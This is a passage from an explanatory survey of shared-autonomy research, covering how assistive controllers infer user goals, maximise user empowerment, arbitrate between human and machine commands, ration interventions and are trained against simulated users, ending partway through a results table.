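$$a = (1-\gamma)h + \gamma w$$

where $h$ is the user's input and $w$ is the action recommended by a separate expert policy.

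The part that infers goals first trains on 1,968 cursor movements with known targets. In a test on other movements, it picked the right target 74.6% of the time after a quarter of the path and 91.2% of the time after half. Reinforcement learning then trains the network that sets $\gamma$. Farhadi and colleagues let the same reward adjust the inference part, because a belief could fit the data well and still lead the system to time its help badly, such as by backing off in a narrow passage. When they froze the inference part after its first training, the system succeeded in 81.5% of trials. Training both parts together from scratch gave 90.7%, and pretraining the inference part before training them together gave 94.9%.

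Twelve people then steered a cursor to targets among obstacles. They succeeded in 98.3% of trials with BRACE, 89.8% with the method of Reddy and colleagues, and 72.1% unaided. Their average times were 3.30, 5.62 and 8.44 seconds, respectively.

Joint training changes what the belief means. A 90% probability for the left-hand target may partly reflect the user's inputs and partly how well the controller steers when given that number. This doesn't matter if only the controller uses the probability, but it could if people see it, and BRACE's interface highlighted the target the system inferred the user wanted.

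Farhadi and colleagues also prove that the best amount of assistance falls as uncertainty about the goal rises. With human users, $\gamma$ averaged 0.28 at the start of a movement and 0.74 later. This seems to contradict the feeding experiment, where the most useful help came while the goal was still uncertain. But the proof assumes that extra assistance is worth more for the true goal than for the average candidate, which isn't so when every goal calls for the same next move. Javdani and colleagues illustrate both situations. When the robot's hand is directly between two objects, no movement helps with both, so assistance should grow with confidence about the goal. When both objects are ahead, moving forward helps even if both are equally likely to be the goal.

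### Users who misunderstand the controls

All these user models treat mistakes as random, so that they cancel out over time. But some users make the same mistake repeatedly because they misunderstand how the machine works. For example, someone operating the arm through a camera that shows a mirror image might push left when they want the bottle on the right. With $\beta$ at 1, five such pushes raise the probability the assistant assigns to the cup from 50% to 99.3%, and further pushes make the inference worse.

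Reddy, Dragan and Levine addressed this problem in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018). They assume that a user's actions are nearly optimal for the world as the user believes it works. If $T_{\text{int}}$ stands for the user's internal idea of how actions change the state, the user model becomes

$$P(a \mid s, g) \propto \exp Q_g(s, a;\, T_{\text{int}})$$

where the action values come from the believed dynamics and not the real ones. For the person with the mirrored camera, the same five pushes now give 99.3% confidence in the bottle.

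A single push left can have two explanations. The user may want the cup and understand the controls, or want the bottle and have the controls backwards. The method learns the user's beliefs about the controls from tasks with known goals, then applies them to tasks with unknown goals. The assistant can also use those beliefs without inferring a goal. It works out what the user expected an input to do and takes the action that has that effect. If the user has the controls backwards, it moves the arm right when they push left. In simulations and a study with 12 people, this approach modelled users' intentions more accurately.

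The assistant has to change its correction as the user learns. If the user works out that the picture is mirrored and starts pushing in the correct direction, an assistant that still reverses every push will cause the error it used to prevent.

### What the outcome can teach

Judgments of the outcome have a different use. Reddy and colleagues split the reward into two parts:

$$R(s,a,s') = R_{\text{general}}(s,a,s') + R_{\text{feedback}}(s,a,s')$$

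The designer writes the general part of the reward, which covers what any user would want. In Lunar Lander, it penalised speed and tilt. The feedback part depends on the user's private goal, so nobody can write it in advance, but the assistant can observe its value when somebody supplies it. In the same game, this part gave a large bonus for landing at the intended site and a large penalty for crashing or flying out of bounds.

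The assistant learns to fly from the general part of the reward, which is available at every step. It learns what the user's commands mean from the feedback part, which usually comes once, at the end. In ordinary reward learning, people's feedback identifies good behaviour. Here, two identical landings can receive opposite feedback because the user wanted different sites. The assistant's sensor readings are the same both times and only the commands differ, so it can predict the feedback only by learning how commands relate to sites.

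Reddy and colleagues showed the difference by training a separate assistant with each of several simulated users and then swapping the assistants. One user never pressed anything, so its assistant had no chance to learn what commands meant. With a slow-reacting user, that assistant still did nearly as well as the assistant trained with that user, succeeding in 29% of 100 landings compared with 31%. The slow-reacting user's commands were mostly sensible already, and the assistants were built to stay close to a command that was good enough.

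Another simulated user only signalled where the landing site was, by firing a side thruster to move towards it. This user ignored gravity and never used the main engine, so following its commands literally would end in a crash. With this user, the assistant that had trained without commands landed successfully in 2% of attempts, while the one that had trained with the user did so in 46%.

Feedback of this kind is scarce. A yes-or-no judgment carries at most one bit of information, and people flew only 30 assisted landings in the game and 20 with the real drone. Reddy and colleagues therefore trained their assistants in simulation before anyone took part, then adjusted them with each person's data. If the system has a list of possible goals, it can calculate the feedback part itself by checking whether the outcome matches the goal, so the user doesn't need to press a button.

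### Keeping only the part that every user shares

An assistant can also do without the feedback part. Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, note that drivers should avoid collisions and obey traffic laws wherever they're going. Their assistant enforces constraints like these and leaves every decision about the destination to the user. It adds a correction $a_r$ to the user's action $a_h$, and training looks for the smallest corrections that keep the general reward above a threshold $d$:

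$$\min_{\pi_r}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert a_r \rVert\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_{\text{general}}(s_t, a_h^t + a_r^t)\right] > d$$

Without the instruction to keep corrections small, an assistant could avoid collisions by cancelling all the user's commands and keeping the car parked.

Sixteen people played a version of Lunar Lander with this assistant and succeeded in 90% of landings on average. Their success rate also rose on a different task, flying to a target in the air, with the same assistant and no further training. An assistant that learns from landing judgments would have needed new judgments for that task. Schaff and Walter put success rates in the 2018 study at 30% to 80%, but warn against a strict comparison because the controls differed and the earlier study had made the spacecraft harder to crash.

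An assistant that knows only the constraints can keep a poor pilot from crashing, but it can't take them where they want to go. One simulated user, which imitated novices badly, crashed in 99.6% of episodes when flying alone and landed correctly in 0.3%. The assistant trained with it cut crashes to 1.5%, but correct landings stayed at 0.3%.

The constraints weren't entirely neutral between goals, either, because the general reward also encouraged low speed and level flight, which suit someone trying to land but not someone in a hurry. In a harder simulated drone task, again with 16 people, 11 crashed significantly less often with the assistant, but only seven reached the target significantly more often. Participants commonly noticed that the assistant overrode their commands to steady the drone, and more flights ran out of time. A constraint that is neutral between the goals a designer had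 in mind may still interfere with others.

### Increasing the user's influence

While constraints prevent bad outcomes, other methods try to help a user whose goal remains unknown by increasing the user's *empowerment*, a measure of how much their actions can influence what happens next. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a robot that operates several doors. If the robot guesses which room the person wants, it may open the wrong door, so it maximises empowerment instead by opening the doors that lead somewhere new. Opening a door that is too small for the person, or a second door into the same room, would not increase empowerment.

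For a sequence of actions $A$ and the state $S_T$ that follows $T$ steps later, empowerment is

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A \mid s)} \left[ H(S_T \mid s) - H(S_T \mid A, s) \right]$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The difference between the two entropies is the *mutual information* between actions and outcomes, which is how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the outcome. It is large when many outcomes are possible and the person's actions determine which one occurs. If each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable states. Someone who can reach four rooms has two bits of empowerment, and opening a corridor to four more rooms gives them three.

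Du and colleagues first tested the idea on a grid, where heavy blocks trapped a simulated user and the assistant could move the blocks. They compared it with goal inference under good and bad conditions. The table gives the share of trials in which the user reached the goal and, in brackets, the average number of steps in successful trials.

| Assistant | User trapped in a corner | User trapped in the centre |
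|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidates but not the true goal | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Goal inference, every space a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

When the assistant had a short, correct list of possible goals, inferring the user's goal was as reliable as empowerment and faster. If the list was long or wrong, the assistant sometimes put a block on the goal itself. The user then waited beside the block and gave no more clues, and the trial failed.

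Empowerment takes too long to calculate in real time for a continuous task, so Du and colleagues used a substitute for Lunar Lander. From each state, the software simulated ten random sequences of actions and measured the variance of the spacecraft's final positions. Variance measures how widely outcomes spread, but not whether the user's actions cause it. Gusts of wind, for example, would raise the variance without giving the user more influence.

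The substitute still helped. Twenty people played 50 episodes with each of two assistants, and the one with the variance bonus raised successful landings from 17% to 33%. It made the craft slower and more stable, though nobody had programmed it to. Participants also rated their control higher, at 4.7 out of 7 compared with 3.6, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. This assistant had some information about the goal, because its reward still depended on landing at the right site and it received the user's last 20 commands. The experiment therefore shows that empowerment improves an assistant that learns from outcomes, but doesn't show that empowerment can replace those outcomes.

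### Estimating influence from experience

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replace the simulated sequences with a learned estimate. They also change the quantity. *Effective empowerment* measures the influence that the user's actual behaviour has, and not the most they could have:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, I(a^H_t;\, s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

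$I$ is mutual information, $a^H_t$ is the user's action, and $s^+$ is a state drawn at random from the future, with nearer times more likely.

To estimate it, they train neural networks to tell which future states really followed a given moment and which came from elsewhere in the data. One network sees the state and both players' actions, and another sees everything except the user's action. The difference between their scores approximates

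$$\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R)}$$

apart from a constant that doesn't affect the best policy. Suppose a kitchen game is likely to have a full pot soon with probability 60% if the user picks up an onion now, but only 15% averaged over everything the user might do. The ratio is 4, so when the full pot appears, the user's action scores two bits. The assistant uses these scores as its reward.

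In the game Overcooked, two players prepare dishes together. Paired with a simulated user that imitated human play, the new method scored 91.3 in a cramped kitchen, compared with 39.2 for an assistant that inferred the user's reward and 5.1 for the earlier empowerment method. An assistant that moved at random scored 69.3, higher than both of these. In the other two kitchens, reward inference scored at most a point higher than random movement. The new method scored highest in all three kitchens, but the alternatives were weak and no real people took part.

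Myers and colleagues also prove a link between empowerment and reward. If the user's possible goals are spread evenly over all states, every state is reachable and the horizon is long enough, then

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R)} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}(\pi_H)$$

where $\beta$ is the user's precision and $\mathcal{J}$ is the reward the user obtains, averaged over all those goals. Raising empowerment therefore raises a floor under the average. The result promises nothing to a particular user with a particular goal, and real goals are rarely spread evenly. Most people in a kitchen want dinner, and hardly anyone wants the onions on the floor.

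### Writing the predictable code

A coding assistant can complete a line, a function or a whole program, but long suggestions often include a decision the programmer would have made differently. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) uses empowerment to decide where a suggestion should stop. When a programmer writes routine code, the next words are easy to predict, so they have little influence on what the program will become. The assistant should write that code and stop when the programmer has a real choice to make.

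Their method, Empower, takes an existing program, cuts it at a random point and asks a language model how likely the following text is. It trains the assistant to produce the longest continuation whose surprise stays below a threshold $\eta$:

$$i^* = \max\left\{ i : -\log \hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta \right\}$$

Here $\ell_{1:n}$ is the text so far and $\hat\pi$ is the language model's probability for the next $i$ tokens (words or parts of words). In the simulations $\eta$ was 0.32, which corresponds to a combined probability of about 0.80. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.40, the combined probability is 0.90 after three tokens and 0.36 after four, so the suggestion ends after three.

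This training doesn't require anyone to rate suggestions. A language model playing the programmer wrote the 4,138 training programs. In tests on 554 programming problems with the same model in that role, assistants trained this way led to correct programs more often than assistants trained on continuations of fixed or random length. With the smallest assistant model, the success rate was more than double that of the best alternative.

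Eighteen people then tried Empower and an untrained version of the same model limited to 20 tokens, without knowing which was which. Seventy-eight per cent said they would prefer to use Empower. They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% for the alternative, and afterwards deleted 9.56 characters per accepted suggestion, compared with 12.91. Empower made about 208 suggestions per person, and the alternative made 333. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 17 accepted suggestions each for Empower and 21 for the alternative, so most people preferred the assistant from which they accepted fewer suggestions in total. Ellis and colleagues don't report whether participants solved more problems with it. The threshold for this study was much looser, at $\eta = 4$, or a combined probability of about 6%, so a suggestion of 12 tokens at 80% each would still pass.

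### When more influence is not more help

The link between predictable text and empowerment holds in only one direction. Ellis and colleagues rely on the fact that an action can't have more effective empowerment than it has entropy:

$$I(\ell^H_{n+1};\, \ell^+ \mid \ell_{1:n}) \le H(\ell^H_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n})$$

Predictable text must therefore score low, but so can unpredictable text, such as the name of a temporary variable, which is hard to guess but matters little. A choice with low empowerment can still be important. If programmers choose one setting 95% of the time, the choice carries less than 0.3 bits, even if accepting that setting in the other 5% of cases would lose data. This again disadvantages users with unusual goals, as did a standalone policy that always faced the door.

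The same inequality causes a problem when the user is decisive. If someone always takes the same action in a given situation, their choice there has zero entropy, so their effective empowerment is zero, however much the action achieves. The measure works sensibly across many users or many goals, because people who want different things act differently. Applied to one person with one firm intention, it could reward an assistant for leading that person into situations where they waver.

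Pursuing a goal also tends to use up options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child. They will have fewer holiday options, but nobody would want an assistant to stop them from having the child for that reason. A spacecraft that has landed can't go anywhere else, so an assistant rewarded only for the spread of future positions would have no reason to let it land. Du's group avoided this by keeping the reward for landing.

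People may not want the role that empowerment gives them. Du and colleagues describe someone in a hallway blocked by heavy objects, where a robot could either clear the hallway or carry the person down it. Clearing it keeps the person in charge and leaves every destination open, but a person who is too tired to walk would rather be carried. Somebody else may also need those objects where they are. Myers and colleagues note that designers must choose whose empowerment to maximise, and that reversing one sign in the method would produce a system that reduces its target's influence.

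These problems are worst when the assistant has good evidence about the goal and ignores it. Du and colleagues suggest combining goal inference with empowerment, and their grid shows how that might work. Goal inference is faster as long as its list of goals is right. If the assistant puts a block on the true goal and the user stands waiting beside it, switching to empowerment would lead the assistant to move the block away.

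## Choosing actions without taking over from the user

An assistant has to pick an action at every step, however much it knows about the user's goal. A standalone policy takes the action with the highest Q-value. If an assistant did the same, it would interfere with the user's control, because people steer by watching what their last input did. A driver turns the wheel, sees the car swing too far and turns back a little. If a machine replaces the driver's input whenever it computes a better one, the driver can no longer tell from the car's movement what the wheel does. Reddy and colleagues argue that an assistant that consistently ignores its user's commands is therefore likely to receive worse ones.

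In the drone task, the pilot's commands are the assistant's only evidence of where the camera should point. A pilot who presses the key for a clockwise turn and sees the drone slide forward may try other keys or give up, and after that the assistant can infer little about the target from the key presses.

In principle, Q-values could reflect how users react to being ignored, because their reactions affect future rewards. But the assistant would have to learn these reactions from experience, which would frustrate many people. Designers usually write a separate rule for sharing control instead.

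### The closest acceptable action

The rule that Reddy and colleagues used in 2018 discards the bad actions and then takes whichever remaining one is closest to the user's command. It starts by subtracting the lowest Q-value in the current state from all the others:

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \min_{a'} Q(s,a')$$

An action passes if its adjusted value is at least a certain fraction of the best one:

$$Q'(s,a) \ge (1-\alpha)\,Q'(s,a^*)$$

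Here $a^*$ is the best action, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the system tolerates poor commands. In Lunar Lander, an action combines steering (left, right or none) with the main engine (on or off). The system measures how close an action is to the user's command by counting how many of these two settings match.

Suppose the spacecraft is falling fast and the user asks to steer right with the engine off.

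| Action | Value | Settings that match | Passes at α = 0 | Passes at α = 0.5 | Passes at α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, on | 10 | 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| none, on | 8 | 0 | no | yes | yes |
| right, on | 6 | 1 | no | yes | yes |
| right, off | 2 | 2 | no | no | yes |
| left, off | 1 | 1 | no | no | no |
| none, off | 0 | 1 | no | no | no |

The lowest value is 0, so the subtraction changes nothing here. At $\alpha = 0$, only the best action passes, and the craft steers left although the user pushed right. At 0.5, the cutoff is 5 and three actions pass. The one closest to the user's command is steering right with the engine on, so the craft steers as the user wants but with added thrust. At 0.8, the cutoff falls to 2, so the user's command passes and the system carries it out. At 1, the system would carry out any command.

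The user still has some influence at $\alpha = 0$ because the command is part of what the assistant observes, so it affects the values themselves. At that setting, the assistant uses the command as a clue to the goal but doesn't treat it as an order.

The subtraction matters when values are negative. If every value in the table were 100 lower, the best would be −90. Half of that is −45, so without the subtraction no action would pass at $\alpha = 0.5$. With the subtraction, the result is the same as before. Multiplying all the rewards by ten makes no difference either, so a designer who rescales them doesn't have to choose $\alpha$ again.

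But the subtraction also makes the amount of help at a given $\alpha$ depend on the value of the worst action. Suppose the last action in the table led to a disaster worth −990 and the others kept their values. The best adjusted value would then be 1,000 and the user's command would score 992, enough to pass at an $\alpha$ of just 0.01. One terrible option shrinks the relative differences between the others, so the assistant corrects less. Counting matching settings is also a crude measure of similarity. At $\alpha = 0.3$, only the top two actions pass and neither matches any of the command's settings, although not steering is surely closer to steering right than steering left is. The rule also applies to each step separately, so small losses can add up over a game, which can last 1,000 steps.

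### Flying with the 2018 rule

Reddy and colleagues first tried the rule on simulated users. It nearly doubled the slow-reacting user's success rate, and raised the rate from 15% to 24% for a user who took a random action 30% of the time. It had a larger effect on crashes, which fell from 75% to 18.6% for the slow user and from 70% to 16% for the erratic one. Even with this help, both users landed less often than a simulated pilot trained to fly well, which landed in 72% of episodes.

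The best $\alpha$ was about 0.5 for both of these users, but 0 for the user who only signalled where the landing site was.

For the 12 people who played the game, Reddy and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.6, a guess based on the game's difficulty and an average player's skill. When a player pressed nothing, $\alpha$ dropped to 0 and the assistant flew. A player might also press nothing to let the craft drift, so the researchers added a key for drifting. All 12 crashed less often and landed more often with the assistant. The players found it especially useful for avoiding crashes but somewhat inconsistent, and felt that it stabilised the craft so aggressively that it slowed the descent.

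With the real drone, the rule became a switch that gave the pilot full control while they pressed any key ($\alpha = 1$) and no control otherwise ($\alpha = 0$). The pilot saw only the view from the drone's camera. Reddy, Dragan and Levine explain on the project's web page that this made it easy to point the camera but hard to find the landing pad. The four participants rarely reached the pad alone, but reached it consistently with the assistant. They tended to turn the drone towards the object first, then let go of the keys and leave the landing to the assistant. A switch suits this task because the pilot can finish pointing the camera before the assistant starts landing. Reddy and colleagues call the evidence from four people mainly anecdotal.

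In both studies, user and assistant together succeeded more often than the assistant alone, but they also crashed more often. In the simulations, the assistant flying without a user's input crashed in 15.6% of episodes, landed at the right site in 2.6%, and did neither in about 82%. This suggests that the assistant alone crashed less partly because avoiding a crash is easier when the craft doesn't have to reach a particular place. Any $\alpha$ above 0 also lets through some user commands that the assistant would have corrected. Whether the team is an improvement therefore depends on how much worse a crash is than a failure to arrive, which is a small difference in a video game but would be a large one for a drone above a crowd.

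### Averaging two commands

*Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) describes an older method, *policy blending*, which averages movements instead of comparing the values of actions. The robot executes the same kind of weighted average as BRACE, $(1-m)\,U + m\,P$, where $U$ is the user's input, $P$ is the movement that the robot predicts the user wants and $m$ is the robot's share of control. (The paper writes $m$ as $\alpha$, with 0 leaving the user in full control, which is the reverse of $\alpha$ in the 2018 rule.) The share rises with the robot's confidence in its prediction, and the designer sets the amount of help by choosing how steeply it rises. Many earlier systems fit this formula, including some that push a robot away from obstacles and some that take over once the robot is near its target.

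In a study by Dragan and Srinivasa, eight students moved a robot arm with their body movements to grasp one of two objects on a table, while the robot predicted which object they wanted and helped them reach it. In a "timid" mode, the robot's share of control levelled off before it reached full control. In an "aggressive" mode, the robot took over as soon as its confidence in the prediction passed a threshold. The researchers made the prediction right in half the tasks and wrong in the rest. Tasks took 28 seconds on average, and the aggressive mode took 19.4 seconds longer than the timid one. But when the task was hard and the prediction was right, the aggressive mode was faster for every student. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that aggressive help is more efficient overall only if the robot is wrong in less than 16% of cases.

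The study also supports the argument that taking over degrades the user's input. People moved less precisely in the aggressive mode, which made their goal harder to predict from their movements. Some followed the robot's motion without realising that they weren't in control. When the robot headed for the wrong object, people quickly pushed against it, which lowered its confidence and gave them back control, so the mistake only delayed them. In a longer paper, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) conclude that the robot's share of control should depend on its confidence in itself, its confidence in the user, and who the user is.

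Averaging can also turn two good commands into a bad one. Suppose a robot is driving towards a post. The user steers 30 degrees right to avoid it, and the assistant steers 30 degrees left. If the two commands are weighted equally, the robot drives straight into the post. Javdani and colleagues say this happens because a blending system combines two decisions without evaluating the resulting action. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) proves that this kind of blending is in general suboptimal when safety, efficiency and agreement with the user all matter. The 2018 rule avoids the problem by picking one of the available actions instead of mixing them, but it relies on having learned their values accurately.

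An obvious fix, rejecting any user command that looks unsafe, can block good commands. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016) describes a robot in a hallway full of people waiting for a lift. The operator hears that the lift is coming, knows the crowd will clear, and sends the robot straight ahead. The robot's safeguard detects people in the way, overrides the operator and steers the robot to the edge of the hallway, where the moving crowd then blocks its path.

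Trautman's alternative evaluates several possible futures for the operator, the robot and the surroundings, and follows the most probable combination. It can keep an unlikely route through the crowd as an option and take it when the operator points that way. The hallway example is a thought experiment, and the method needs a probability model that covers the operator, robot and surroundings together, which the designer has to approximate.

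Designers can also limit the robot's share of control. The system in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) caps it at 0.8, so the user always has some control, though perhaps not enough to change the robot's direction. If the user pushes right at full strength while the robot pushes left at full strength, the result is $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$, and the robot still goes left.

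### Rationing interventions

All these rules limit how far the assistant can depart from a command, but none limits how often. In *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021) control the number of interventions directly. Schaff and Walter's assistant made the smallest corrections that kept the reward high enough, whereas Tan and colleagues look for the highest reward that a limited number of interventions can achieve. They test three kinds of limit.

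A *budget* lets the assistant override the user a fixed number of times per episode. The assistant can observe how many overrides remain, so it can learn to save them. Once it has used them all, every command goes through unchanged.

A *penalty* subtracts an amount $\lambda$ from the assistant's reward each time it overrides the user. If $\lambda$ is 2, an override is worthwhile only if it adds more than 2 to the expected reward before the penalty.

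With an *adapting penalty*, the user chooses an acceptable rate of intervention $c$ and the software adjusts $\lambda$ during training:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\,(I - c)$$

$I$ is 1 when the assistant overrides the user and 0 when it doesn't, and $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment. If $c$ is 10%, an override raises $\lambda$ by $0.9\eta$ and each step without an override lowers it by $0.1\eta$, so $\lambda$ stays level on average when the assistant overrides one command in ten.

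The budget worked very badly for a slow-reacting simulated user, whose episodes lasted much longer and needed more overrides than it allowed. The fixed penalty gave the best results, including near-optimal scores in *Super Mario Bros.* with 21% of the user's actions overridden, but the right penalty depends on the scale of the rewards. If all the rewards were ten times larger and $\lambda$ stayed at 2, both overrides in the example would become worthwhile.

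The adapting penalty is the easiest to explain to a user. Tan and colleagues say that choosing 10% amounts to saying "I do not want to lose control more than 10% of the time". But the assistant tended to intervene often even when they set the target at 0, 10% or 20%, because a large enough gain in reward still outweighed the penalty. A user who wants very few interventions therefore can't rely on the limit they set, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't serve such a user.

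The tests all used simulated users, who don't mind losing control. The count of overrides also treats every override alike. In the Lunar Lander example, if the user steers right, adding thrust would count against the assistant as much as steering left, although a person would probably object much more to steering left.

### Moving a command towards what experts do

An assistant can improve a command without rewards if it has recordings of experts. In *To the Noise and Back*, Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023) train a diffusion model on the actions of expert policies pursuing many different goals. Diffusion models, which are also used to generate images, learn to turn random noise into realistic examples by removing the noise in small steps. Because the training data leaves out the goals, the model learns what experts do in a given situation, whatever they are trying to reach.

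At run time, the system adds noise to the user's command $a^h$ and the model cleans up the result:

$$\tilde a = w\,a^h + \sqrt{1-w^2}\;\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $w$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the system adds more noise. The designer sets the *forward diffusion ratio*, which is the fraction of the full noising process to run. At a ratio of 0, the command goes through unchanged, while at 1, noise replaces it completely and the robot takes a random expert action.

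Suppose that in some situation experts steer either fully left (−1) or fully right (+1), and the user gives a hesitant push of +0.5. Suppose cleaning up always produces the nearer expert action. With light noise ($w = 0.96$), the system turns the push into a full right turn about 96% of the time. With heavy noise ($w = 0.28$), it does so only 56% of the time, barely more often than chance. In both cases it avoids the middle course that averaging might produce, because no expert takes it.

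The experiments showed the same trade-off. In Lunar Lander, success rose with the diffusion ratio up to a point and then fell. In a simpler task with two goals, a simulated user always wanted the one on the left, but at high ratios the system went left and right about equally often. At a ratio of 0.4, a slow-reacting simulated user's success rate in Lunar Lander rose from 21% to 75%. Seventeen people also played the game. With assistance, their success rate rose from 1.8% to 32.4% and their crash rate fell from 98.2% to 61.2%.

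The method assumes that what the user wants appears in the expert data. If it doesn't, the model will pull the user's commands towards some other goal. The method can also hinder a skilled user. In a task where a robot arm pushed a block, help lowered a simulated expert's success rate from 99% to 94.7%. Speed was also a problem, because removing noise in many steps keeps the user waiting. *FlashBack* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier diffusion methods as too slow for practical real-time help, and uses a faster type of model that cleans up a command in a single evaluation.

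### Intervening only when every goal agrees

A designer chooses the tolerance in the 2018 rule, the diffusion ratio and the fixed penalty in advance, but how much help a person needs can change from second to second. McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024) make this criticism in *Shared Autonomy with IDA* and propose a test to apply at each moment. Their method, Interventional Diffusion Assistance (IDA), replaces the user's action only if the assistant's action would be better whatever the user's goal is.

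For each possible goal $g$ in a list $G$, the system compares the value of the assistant's action $a^R$ with that of the user's action $a^H$:

$$A = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \text{sign}\left[\,Q_g(s,a^R) - Q_g(s,a^H)\,\right]$$

The sum goes up by 1 for each goal where the assistant's action is better and down by 1 for each goal where it is worse. The assistant intervenes only when $A$ equals 1.

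Their version of Lunar Lander has nine possible landing sites. If the user is about to tip the spacecraft over, the assistant's action is better for all nine sites, so it replaces the user's. Now suppose the user slides to the right, and the assistant's alternative would be better for eight sites but worse for the one furthest right. $A$ is then 7/9, and the user keeps control. This protects users with unusual goals, but someone who slides right by mistake gets no correction.

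Eight people each played 90 games alone, 90 with a diffusion assistant like Yoneda's that was always active, and 90 with IDA.

| Outcome | Alone | Always-on assistant | IDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landed at the right site | 14.0% | 68.2% | 91.7% |
| Landed elsewhere | 0.2% | 14.4% | 0.0% |
| Crashed | 85.8% | 3.6% | 8.2% |
| Ran out of time | 0.0% | 13.8% | 0.1% |

The always-on assistant had the fewest crashes, but 28% of its games ended in the wrong place or with the craft still in the air. As in the 2018 studies, it was safer partly because it didn't always reach the target. People found the game easier with IDA than with the always-on assistant and felt more in control. They also thought their inputs affected the spacecraft about as much with IDA as when they flew alone.

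McMahan and colleagues say the test has no settings to tune, but someone must still supply the list of goals, and the diffusion assistant that proposes the actions has a diffusion ratio to set. The test also needs accurate values for every goal, which the researchers got by training an expert policy in simulation with the goals visible. When they always started training from the same position, the values were poor in unfamiliar states and IDA was less effective. They prove that IDA won't make a nearly optimal user perform worse, but the proof takes the values as given.

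IDA can work with a rough list of goals. In a different game, a simulated arm had to touch targets, and a user who made random movements hit 1.6 targets a minute alone and 3.3 with IDA. When the researchers replaced the true range of targets with a set of positions the arm might move to next, the user still hit 2.9 a minute with IDA.

### Sharing control with a pretrained robot model

Many current robots run on a *vision-language-action model*, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Such a model doesn't usually come with a table of values for every goal. In *SAPS* (2026), Zhou and colleagues therefore return to blending, which needs only the model's final movement and no retraining. While the user isn't touching the controls, the model has full control. When the user does touch them, one of three rules applies. The user takes over completely, or the two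 commands get equal weight, or the model's share depends on how well they agree:

$$m = \frac{1}{1+e^{-6\cos\theta}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two commands. The model's share is 99.8% when they point the same way, 50% when they are at right angles, and 0.2% when they are opposed. The designer picks the rule, but the user decides how much help to take at each moment by touching the controls or letting go.

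Under equal weighting, a user who pushes directly against the model with equal force can only stop the robot. One simulated task in Zhou's study required people to push against the model for some time, which probably explains why equal weighting did no better than unaided control. Both succeeded in 44.0% of trials, compared with 65.5% for takeover and 75.0% for the agreement rule. On the physical robot, takeover came first with 77.4%, followed by the agreement rule with 67.2%, equal weighting with 64.3% and unaided control with 34.5%.

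People's preferences shifted in the same way. The agreement rule got seven of 14 first-place votes in simulation, but takeover got six of 13 on the physical robot. With each of the three rules, people were active at the controls less than half the time on average.

The system doesn't average the commands for the gripper, which should be either open or closed. After the user opens or closes it, the model can't reverse that choice for a while (five seconds on the physical robot), which reduces the chance of dropping something.

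Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the system can fail when the model is confidently wrong, and that both kinds of blending can still steer the robot into an obstacle. Suppose the model steers 45 degrees left of a post and the user steers 45 degrees right. Their commands are at right angles, so even the agreement rule gives them equal weight, and the robot moves straight towards the post. The user can regain control by pushing directly against the model's movement, but has to think of this in time.

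*BlenDAgger* (2026), a system for people who correct a robot while it gathers training data, combines agreement with two other signals. It also gives the user more control when the scene is unlike anything in the model's training data, and when the user pushes harder. With the post ahead, a user who pushed harder to the right would get more control over the steering without having to back up first.

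## Training against a model of the user

Most of these rules for sharing control rely on something learned through practice, such as action values or a correction to the user's command. A standalone policy can practise by itself, with a reward model like the one Christiano and colleagues used to score its behaviour. An assistant needs a user in its training environment, because a reward model doesn't supply joystick input, and what happens after each of the assistant's actions depends on what the user does next.

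Few people could work with an assistant for long enough to train it. For example, Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft, and it practised for about 8.2 million steps, or about 5,500 full-length games. People took about 20 minutes to build 95% of a house, so at that pace one person would have to play for about 1,800 hours. Designers therefore start the training without a user, or use a model in place of the user.

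### Practising without the user

Reddy and colleagues first trained their assistants in simulation, without human participants, since avoiding crashes is useful whatever the user wants. They then continued the training with each person's data, which is called *fine-tuning*. For the drone, they used a simplified simulation with perfect sensors and no outside forces. Each simulated flight had a random camera direction that was hidden from the assistant, as in the real task.

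Training with a person also restricts the choice of algorithm. The usual form of deep Q-learning updates the neural network after every step, which can make the controls lag while somebody is flying, so Reddy and colleagues used a version that updates only between episodes. Q-learning also suits this setting because it can learn from actions the assistant wouldn't have chosen, and an assistant that stays close to the user's commands takes many such actions.

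The 2018 test that swapped assistants between simulated users shows how much an assistant's performance depends on which user it trained with. The table gives the full results as the percentage of successful landings out of 100.

| Assistant trained with | Tested with no input | Tested with signalling user | Tested with slow user | Tested with erratic user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No input | 2 | 2 | 29 | 4 |
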